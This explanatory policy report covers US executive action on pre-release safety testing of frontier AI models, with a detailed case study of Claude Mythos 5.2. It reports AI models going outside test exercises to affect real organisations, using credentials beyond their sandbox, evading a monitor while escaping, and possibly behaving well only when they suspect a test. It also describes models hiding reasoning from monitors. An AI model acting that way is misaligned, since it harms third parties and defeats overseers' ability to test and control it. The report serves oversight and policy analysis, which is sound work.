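# Requiring Safety Tests and Guardrails Before Powerful AI Models Are Released: US Executive Policy

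## What it means to require a safety test before release

Pre-release safety testing means measuring what a new AI model can do, and how well its safeguards hold, before people outside the company can use it. In the United States, most of this testing is voluntary. Congress has passed no law requiring companies to test their most powerful general-purpose models before release, so the executive branch has mostly handled the issue since 2023. President Joe Biden used an executive order to make companies report their test results, but President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2026, after models appeared that could carry out long computer attacks with little human help, Trump began inviting companies to show such models to the government before release.

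A call for "mandatory testing" leaves most details open, including which models must be tested and what happens to a model that does badly. Specifying those details requires some terminology.

### Models, weights and guardrails

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, which makes the definition awkward to write into a rule. The developer is the company or group that trains the model and decides on its release. Training is the long computation that sets the model's weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that make up the finished model. The weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone who has the files can run the model and, with some further training, remove the restraints the developer put in.

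Guardrails are measures that limit harm from a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also add filters that block dangerous questions or answers, monitor accounts for misuse, restrict who gets access, and protect the model's weights from theft. Of these measures, only the trained refusals are part of the weights themselves. Filters and monitoring work only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls.

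Restricted access can be the main guardrail. In 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of its model Claude Mythos because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), the company instead gave Mythos to a select group of private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government, so that they could prepare.

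A pre-deployment evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, made before anyone puts the model to use. Testers might measure whether it can plan a cyberattack, whether it deceives the people it works for, or whether a determined user can get it to do things it normally refuses to do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the model Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. Ball and Frazier write that the same work would take humans 20 hours. Someone still has to decide how much hacking skill is too much, and whether the guardrails make up for it, before such a result can count as a pass or a fail.

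### Four points in a model's life

Before training, there is no model to test, but officials could examine the developer's plan for how much computing power it will use, what abilities it expects the model to have, and how it will protect the weights. Tests on earlier or smaller models can help forecast what the new model will be able to do. If officials step in this early, nobody has to undo anything. But forecasts may be wrong, and a rule based on one could delay harmless projects and allow dangerous ones.

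The next point at which a test could be required is before internal deployment, when the developer starts using a model inside the company before outsiders can use it. Testers now have a real model to examine, but employees may want to use it immediately to write code or to run as an agent, which carries out many steps on a computer by itself. An agent with an internet connection can do damage even while only the company is using it. A rule that applies only at public release doesn't cover this period, and the government may not know the period has begun unless the developer tells it.

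Most proposals apply to the third point, external release. A developer can release a model in stages, first to a few chosen partners, then to paying customers, then to everybody, so a rule has to specify which stage counts. If a problem turns up later, the developer can still tighten the filters, close accounts or withdraw the model.

A developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, according to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISSI, the federal testing centre, assessed the model, but whatever the centre found, nobody could recall the copies that people had already downloaded. A sensible test before the weights are published would therefore measure the model with its guardrails off, since some users will remove them.

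### From pledge to licence

A government's demand for safety testing can vary in firmness as well as timing. The weakest form is a pledge, in which a company makes a public promise and loses reputation, and perhaps goodwill in Washington, if it breaks that promise. In the White House accord of September 2026, for example, six companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies have since accepted deadlines, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that these are also voluntary and that the auditors have no set date by which they must finish.

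A duty to publish means that a company must make its safety testing public. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. Outsiders can then criticise the tests or notice that the company skipped some. But the company can still release a model after publishing an alarming result.

Under a duty to report, a company must give its test results to the government, which can receive details too sensitive to publish. Biden's 2023 executive order imposed this kind of duty. Officials still depend on the tests that the company chose to run and on its account of them.

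If developers must give the government access to a model, government testers can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand such access. In the United States, access has so far been voluntary. The standards agency NIST signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that those agreements did not make the testing public or cover every frontier company.

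Under licensing, the strongest form, a developer may not release a model until the government approves it, just as a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration clears it. Under every weaker form, a developer that hears nothing from the government can go ahead. Trump's June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes a clause meant to keep its section on frontier models from being read as authority for licensing.

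A policy can be partly voluntary and partly compulsory. Under the June order, a developer can decline to give the government access, but it cannot opt out of having the government assess its model's hacking abilities, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Developers can also face considerable pressure to take part in voluntary testing. Ball and Frazier, who favour a voluntary testing period, expect developers to agree partly because they would fear the headlines if a company skipped federal testing and cyberattacks followed, and partly because cooperation may help them avoid a compulsory scheme. That seems right for a large company with a reputation to protect, but it is much less clear why it would hold for a developer that has little to lose or is in a hurry.

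### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the President. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but Richards (2021) explained to Congress in *Executive Orders* that presidents are widely accepted to have this power. In one of the first orders, George Washington asked the heads of the executive departments for an account of their affairs. The simplest use of an order is still to instruct officials, who comply because they work for the President.

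An executive order can require an AI company to test a model before release only if the President has a source of power to impose that requirement, in practice usually a statute in which Congress has delegated it. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Courts still use Justice Robert Jackson's analysis from that case. Under it, the President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, lowest when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain when Congress has done neither.

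So the legal fight over compulsory AI testing is largely a fight over what old statutes allow. The usual candidate is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President direct and question industry for national defense. Biden's order relied on it. Ball and Frazier doubt that it stretches to compulsory vetting of models. They go through the law part by part:

- Title I lets the President make companies accept defense contracts and put them first in line.
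- Title III offers loan guarantees and grants to increase production of critical goods.
- Title VII includes a power to gather information from companies, which they read as a way to find weak points in supply chains.

They argue that none of this fits a command to hand over a model for inspection. The argument looks stronger against compelled access than against compelled reporting, because a demand for the results of tests a company has already run is at least recognisably a request for information. No court settled the question while Biden's order was in force.

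Writing in early May 2026, Ball and Frazier also briefly considered two other laws, one on economic emergencies and one on communications, and concluded that courts would probably not accept either as a basis for vetting. In June the administration used export controls, which were not on their list, to make Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model. That action targeted one company's models and created no general duty to test. Still, it is a reason to be careful about saying flatly that the President cannot stop a release.

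An order can also affect companies indirectly, by setting conditions on the software that agencies buy. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a national security memorandum that, according to the Congressional Research Service, requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. Developers have to meet this requirement only if they want to sell to those agencies.

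Richards warns that the next president can generally undo an executive order with a signature. Trump revoked Biden's less than fifteen months after it was issued, but he would have needed Congress to repeal a testing requirement in a statute.

### Agencies and dates

Three agencies have the largest roles in the policies described below. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body within NIST at the Commerce Department, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers, mainly for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, runs the classified side of this work, and under the June order its director decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency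 (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and utilities, defend theirs.

CAISI's name has changed twice. It was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary renamed it CAISI, which Carvao (2025) interprets as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Most documents from the period use CAISI.

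The main federal events run as follows:

- July 21, 2023: Seven companies pledge to the Biden White House that they will test models before release.
- October 30, 2023: Biden signs the order that compels developers to report test results.
- August 29, 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic agree to give the AI Safety Institute access to new models.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order.
- June 3, 2025: The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
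- May 5, 2026: NIST announces agreements for CAISI to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary review and classified testing.
- June 2026: The administration makes Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model.
- September 29, 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord.
- December 3, 2026: The White House publishes deadlines for the accord's commitments.

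### Five questions for every case

1. What triggers the duty? A trigger is the measure that decides which models a rule covers. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, is easy to count and known in advance, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A test score is closer to the danger, except that somebody has to run the test before anyone knows whether the rule applies. Secrecy raises a further difficulty. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained to readers on X that developers can neither see nor contest the NSA's benchmark, in remarks that Breaking Defense quoted.

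2. Which tests count? A rule that asks for "a safety test" invites the easiest one available. Official guidance is still thin. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) concerns tests of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. It came out on November 24, 2026 as a first draft, open for comment until February 22.

3. Who tests? With cars, a federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards, a comparison that ABC News drew in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). With AI, safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026). "Entirely" is a little strong. CAISI reported in May that it had completed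 more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, as Digital Watch recorded in *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. But CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year and, by November, had stopped publishing its research, so the public has little to set against the companies' own accounts.

4. At what stage, and for how long? A company can satisfy a rule about release while its staff have been using the model for months. Time matters too. Ball and Frazier suggest testing two or three weeks before general release, and the June order allows up to 30 days. The Congressional Research Service cautions that the review may be too short to find the risks.

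5. What follows failure or refusal? After a bad result a developer might have to fix the model, delay it, or keep it from some users. It might also have to do nothing at all. Refusal needs its own answer, because a company that expects to do badly has the most reason to stay away. The June 2026 order sets no penalty for either.

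## Which tests could count, and what a pass shows: the case of Claude Mythos 5.2

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong guardrails around hacking and biology, and anyone may use it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser guardrails, for organisations that apply to use it in security or biomedical work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Before the release, Anthropic's staff, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, had all tested the model, though no federal law required the tests or the guardrails.

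A federal rule requiring Mythos 5.2 to pass "a safety test" before release could have meant any of at least four kinds of test, and a model can do well on one kind and badly on another.

### Four kinds of test

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do when someone asks it to do harm. Testers usually switch off the guardrails first so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. A common hacking test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AISI ran one such challenge 43 times on an earlier model, Mythos 5, and that in nine runs the model went outside the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

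AISI tested whether Mythos 5.2 could break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits which files, tools and networks a model can reach. Researchers told a pre-release version, with its safeguards off, to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program watched its actions but could not read its written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts the model made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's calculation left out the 64% of runs in which the model refused. If those runs are included, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. For a capability test, 45% is the more relevant figure, because a thief who had the weights could train the refusals away. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that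 needed the most complicated steps.

Testers can't have people build chemical weapons to measure how much a model helps, so they rely on written questions and stand-in tasks. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring method) for judging how risky a model is in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that it was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI, the federal testing centre. Anthropic sorts its own chemical and biological results into two levels. A model at CB-1 has abilities relevant to making known weapons, and a model at CB-2 has abilities relevant to making new ones. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, at CB-1, according to that model's *System Card* (2026), the document in which a developer describes a new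 model and the tests it ran. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

In this kind of test, a model's success is better evidence than its failure. If the model fails, the testers may have prompted it badly or given it too little time or the wrong tools. A test can also be too easy to be informative. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, which would have required writing harder tasks.

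Behaviour tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. It did so in 3.1% of them, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This is compatible with AISI's 45% because AISI had told the model to escape, whereas Anthropic was checking whether it would stay inside.

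Experts test guardrails by trying to defeat them, and they usually measure how long that takes. AISI's experts once took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. With the next generation of models they took several hours, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way around the protections of every system they tested. A rule requiring unbreakable guardrails would therefore ban all of those systems, but a rule could instead require guardrails to hold for a stated number of expert hours. Stronger filters can also block more harmless requests. Anthropic temporarily gave Opus 5.5 a wider margin against jailbreaks while it worked on how often the filters do this.

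A guardrail result applies only to the configuration the testers attacked. A pass for Fable 5.2 would be almost no evidence about Mythos 5.2, even though the two models have the same weights.

In an uplift study, testers ideally split volunteers at random into two groups, give only one group the model, set both the same task and compare the results. This comes closest to measuring how much more dangerous the model makes a person, which is what an official wants to know.

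For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave participants two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one involving rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, quotes the results. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

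Those comparisons rest on graders' estimates and participants' self-reports, which are weaker evidence than the performance of a control group that did the work unaided. It is also unclear how a pass-or-fail rule should treat a tool that gets experts to a weak plan much faster. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, but doubts that this method will give warning before a later model crosses that threshold.

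### The sandbox result and test awareness

The more than twelvefold fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test is too large to plausibly be chance. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could be, because testers would need about 120,000 scenarios for each model to tell 3.1% from 3.3% reliably by the usual statistical standards. The results suggest that the two newer models behaved about equally well, and both far better than Mythos 5.

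It is harder to say whether they would behave as well outside a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, or test awareness. It means that a pass may not distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that does so only when it suspects a test, just as a clean speed camera record doesn't distinguish a driver who never speeds from one who slows down for every camera.

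Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and breaks the rules in 3.1% of all scenarios. In the 4% where it doesn't suspect a test, its rate of rule-breaking could be anywhere from zero, if none of the breaches happened there, to 78%, if all of them did (3.1 divided by 4). This is an illustration and not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, since the 96% comes from AISI's test and the 3.1% from Anthropic's.

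Anthropic also measured awareness, using a stricter definition. Its investigators used tools that read signals inside the model, and an AI judge scored each transcript of a behavioural audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Using 43% instead of 96% in the calculation above lowers the worst case from 78% to about 5%. The result therefore depends heavily on the definition, and a rule that only told developers to "report test awareness" would let them choose it.

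In cheema's view, the more important gap is that the system card has little on how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, including whether it makes it better or worse. A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. AISI's researchers re-created the capture-the-flag exercise that had gone wrong and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on bad grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it had said that an attack would harm real people.

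Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. But according to Help Net Security, it concedes that the model says more often than other recent Claude models that it suspects a test, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Under the company's written principles, Claude should act the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covered earlier models, lists as limitations that test awareness may be more common, and models' hidden abilities stronger, than the company believes.

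AISI draws a gloomier conclusion that extends beyond this model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected. One of these properties is that models need to reason in writing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out its steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes; the previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. AISI still finds monitors useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

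The company and the institute also disagree about why newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in replays of the exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of the test. Either would produce a drop like the one from 39% to 3.1%. One way to tell them apart would be to run the same scenarios while raising and lowering the model's suspicion that it is being tested, and see whether the rate changes.

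Until someone does that for a given model, good and bad results deserve different treatment. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A regulator could adopt that rule and refuse to let developers dismiss a failure because the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested would still count as evidence, but it would not be enough for approval on its own.

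### What three hundred clean trials prove

A long run of good behaviour in tests usually can't rule out rare failures, even when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. This limit makes test awareness more worrying.

Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and see no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. A model that fails 1% of the time would therefore pass all 300 trials with a probability of 4.9%. Statisticians who work at 95% confidence rule out only the failure rates that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time, which for 300 trials means rates above 0.99%. For any long test without failures, three divided by the number of trials gives roughly this cut-off.

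At a million uses a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, and even then the model could fail once a day.

| Independent trials, no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
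| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 100 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But a model that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass the 300-trial test 99.7% of the time, and after release it would fail about ten times a day. Ten rude replies a day would hardly matter, but an agent logging in to a hospital with somebody else's password would be serious.

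Anthropic has found failures about this rare in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests found three cases, about one in 47,000, in which Anthropic's models entered real outside systems. A random sample of 300 of those transcripts would have missed all three more than 99% of the time.

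The upper limit also depends on the trials being independent. If the 300 trials are 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the model responds the same way every time to a given scenario, then the testers have only 30 independent results and the upper limit rises to 9.5%. Repeating a scenario is easier than writing a new one, so a rule that counts trials would reward developers for repeating scenarios.

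Test scenarios also differ from ordinary use because testers write them to tempt the model. Most users do not leave credentials in a broken sandbox, so multiplying Anthropic's 3.1% by a million uses a day would not give a sound estimate of 31,000 daily breaches. A low rate in a hard test is therefore more reassuring than that calculation suggests. Test awareness makes a low rate less reassuring, and running more trials does not help. If a model takes all three million trials for tests, the results may not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

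### What a rule would have to specify

A rule would have to specify which version of the model needs testing. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release, and concern an early snapshot. METR discloses this, but a rule that required only "an evaluation of the model" would not oblige a tester to do so, or a developer to show that the released model was close to the tested one. A tester could record a digital fingerprint of the weights for comparison at release. The record would also need to describe the guardrails, since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would have the same fingerprint.

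Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. If a model has a 2% chance of completing an attack on any one attempt, a tester who tries once will almost certainly report that it can't, but one who tries a hundred times has an 87% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An attacker can try a hundred times too. A rule should therefore set a minimum number of attempts, along with the tools and computing time the model gets, and specify how to handle refusals. Anthropic tested how well Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign by using a variant with reduced safety training, which is a sensible way to keep refusals from hiding an ability. The alternative is to leave refusals out of the count, as AISI did, but then the testers don't learn what the model would have done in the 64% of runs where it refused.

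Outside testers' findings are limited by the access they get. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days with the model, through the interface that customers' software uses but with the model's reasoning visible. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. That may be a good use of ten days, but it means the outside tester relies on the company for much of what it knows. If models keep getting better at solving problems without writing out their steps, testers will also learn less from reading their reasoning. Anthropic's 43% figure came from signals inside the model, which a tester with only the customers' interface could not have measured. A rule about test awareness would therefore have to give outsiders access to those signals or accept the developer's word.

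Developers have the most discretion over where to set the threshold for passing a test. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not said clearly what biology score would have put Mythos 5.2 over the threshold. The company can also change its thresholds, and its August risk report lists updated ones for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. The results on AI research have come close to the threshold. In September Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. In November METR put the speed-up at about 1.9 times, possibly as high as 3, and Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

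If the threshold is 2 and the best estimate is 1.9, with a range running up to 3, whether the developer passes depends on who has to prove what. A rule might allow the release unless the best estimate exceeds the threshold, or it might make the developer show that the true figure is very probably below it. With evidence this uncertain, that choice would decide most of the hard cases. Officials can also keep the threshold secret, as the NSA does with its threshold for hacking ability. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the measures in the framework it finalised in August. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the test is any good.

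An outside tester can be more or less independent of the developer. Anthropic did not pay METR for its work on Mythos 5.2, which removes one obvious pressure. But Anthropic could review and edit METR's first draft of the summary before METR signed off on the final text. In its report on Opus 5.5, METR warned that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to assess the model's alignment. A rule that required only "an external evaluation" would count that report as a pass on both matters, though METR examined neither. At a minimum, the rule should require the tester to state which claim it checked and let it publish without the developer's edits, except to remove dangerous details.

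Developers also keep changing their models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Developers can also adjust filters between releases without changing the weights. If every adjustment required new tests, a company that found a gap in its filters would have a reason to delay fixing it. A better rule would require retesting when the weights change or when the developer loosens a guardrail or gives the model new tools, but would let the developer tighten protections immediately.

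Frequent retesting depends on testers being available. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident with Mythos 5 and resumed most of its work around October 1, after it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic released two models in September, during the pause. If a rule had required AISI's hacking test, officials would have had to delay both models or allow their release without the test. A rule that relies on a single tester should specify what happens when that tester is unavailable.

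### NIST's attempt at shared measures

All of this would be easier if testers used common measures. In July 2026, NIST announced a shared testing platform, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), run by its Technology Test and Evaluation Division. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) explains that developers volunteer their models and NIST tests them on data it keeps private.

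Public benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, and then a high score may reflect memorization. Hidden test data avoids this problem because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. Scores on the same hidden questions are also comparable across companies, while the results in different companies' system cards often aren't.

AITE measures performance, though. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as grading models in select areas. The first of its four phases has three tasks, all image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None measures whether a model can break into a network or whether its guardrails hold. NIST will accept very few outside tests and models in this phase, while it works out how to collaborate with partners, and only a small number in the next.

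Britain's AISI has started with dangerous capabilities. According to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it wants to develop shared technical practice with the companies, which could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements. An American agency that had to write a compulsory test today could use AITE's method of keeping the data hidden, but it would have to find hacking and weapons tests elsewhere. Hiding the data also would not stop a model from recognising that it was being tested.

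## Company pledges and voluntary federal testing, 2023 to 2026

Most of the model testing that federal officials have arranged since 2023 depends on promises by the companies. The first promises came on July 21, 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

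### What the companies promised

The full text of the commitments is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first was to red-team models, which means having people attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The companies would use both their own staff and outside experts for every major public release. They would give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, models' ability to use tools and copy themselves, and harms to society such as bias. They also promised to publish their safety evaluations and protect unreleased weights from theft. Most of the seven companies already red-teamed their models internally. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, the new part was that all of them agreed to let outsiders test models before release.

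The text set no minimum hours for this testing and no qualifications for the testers, so a company could arguably have complied by having one expert test a model for an afternoon. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account.

More seriously, the companies promised to run tests but not to act on the results. None of the eight commitments requires a company to hold back a model that does badly, even though the introduction includes a duty to make products safe before the public gets them. The testing promise also covered only public releases, not internal deployment.

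The commitments that mention particular models applied only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If that frontier moves over time, a new model that only matches the best competing model is exempt. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best one. Under that wording, these commitments did not cover a cheaper model slightly weaker than the company's flagship, even if it could do serious harm.

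The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation covering the same issues came into force. Biden's October 2023 order built on them by making developers report test results, but Trump revoked the order and left the pledges alone. The pledges should still apply by their own terms, unless a state or European law counts as that regulation.

### Did the companies keep their word?

The most thorough study of whether companies kept their commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because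 the commitments were vague.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Scores on the promises closest to pre-release testing were low:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
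|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 |
| External red-teaming | 8 |
| Red-teaming that covers all the named risks | 2 |
| Sharing non-public safety information with government | 2 |
| Publishing safety evaluations | 5 |

Seven companies promised outside testing in July 2023. Nearly a year and a half later, there was public evidence of such testing for only four of them: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

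Companies also scored poorly on protecting their model weights. According to the paper's main text, eleven of them scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in the text and full marks in the results table.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI, for example, got credit for external red-teaming but none for internal. It would be odd for all three to invite outsiders to attack their models and never try it themselves, so they probably didn't publish their internal work. Companies also have a legitimate reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Some of the scoring was generous, however. The average for labelling AI-made images and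 audio was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models got full marks.

The study also can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did, since some were red-teaming before they signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did differently because of it. They also want commitments to specify what evidence would count as keeping them. Outsiders currently have little against which to check a company's claim that it has kept its promise.

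### Agreements with the federal centre

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies credited with sharing information with government, earned that credit by signing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. NIST announced on August 29, 2024, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, that each company had signed a memorandum of understanding. The institute would get access to major new models before and after release, research ways to measure and reduce risks with the companies, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) points out that the memoranda are not legally binding.

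Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements with CAISI on May 5, 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, which is necessary for testing dangerous capabilities. The agreements allow testing on classified systems, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

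*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the administration disclosed neither the details of the agreements nor any controls it would impose after a bad result. Later that month, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed text about the three new agreements from its website without explanation. The public therefore doesn't know whether developers must provide access for a set number of days, or how many.

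### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's model o1 before its release on December 5, 2024, and theirs is one of the few tests with a detailed public record. They compared o1 with four models that were already public: two earlier ones from OpenAI and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* says the testers had access for "a limited period" but doesn't give its length. The version they received lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. It also made mistakes in using software tools, which the testers had to work around.

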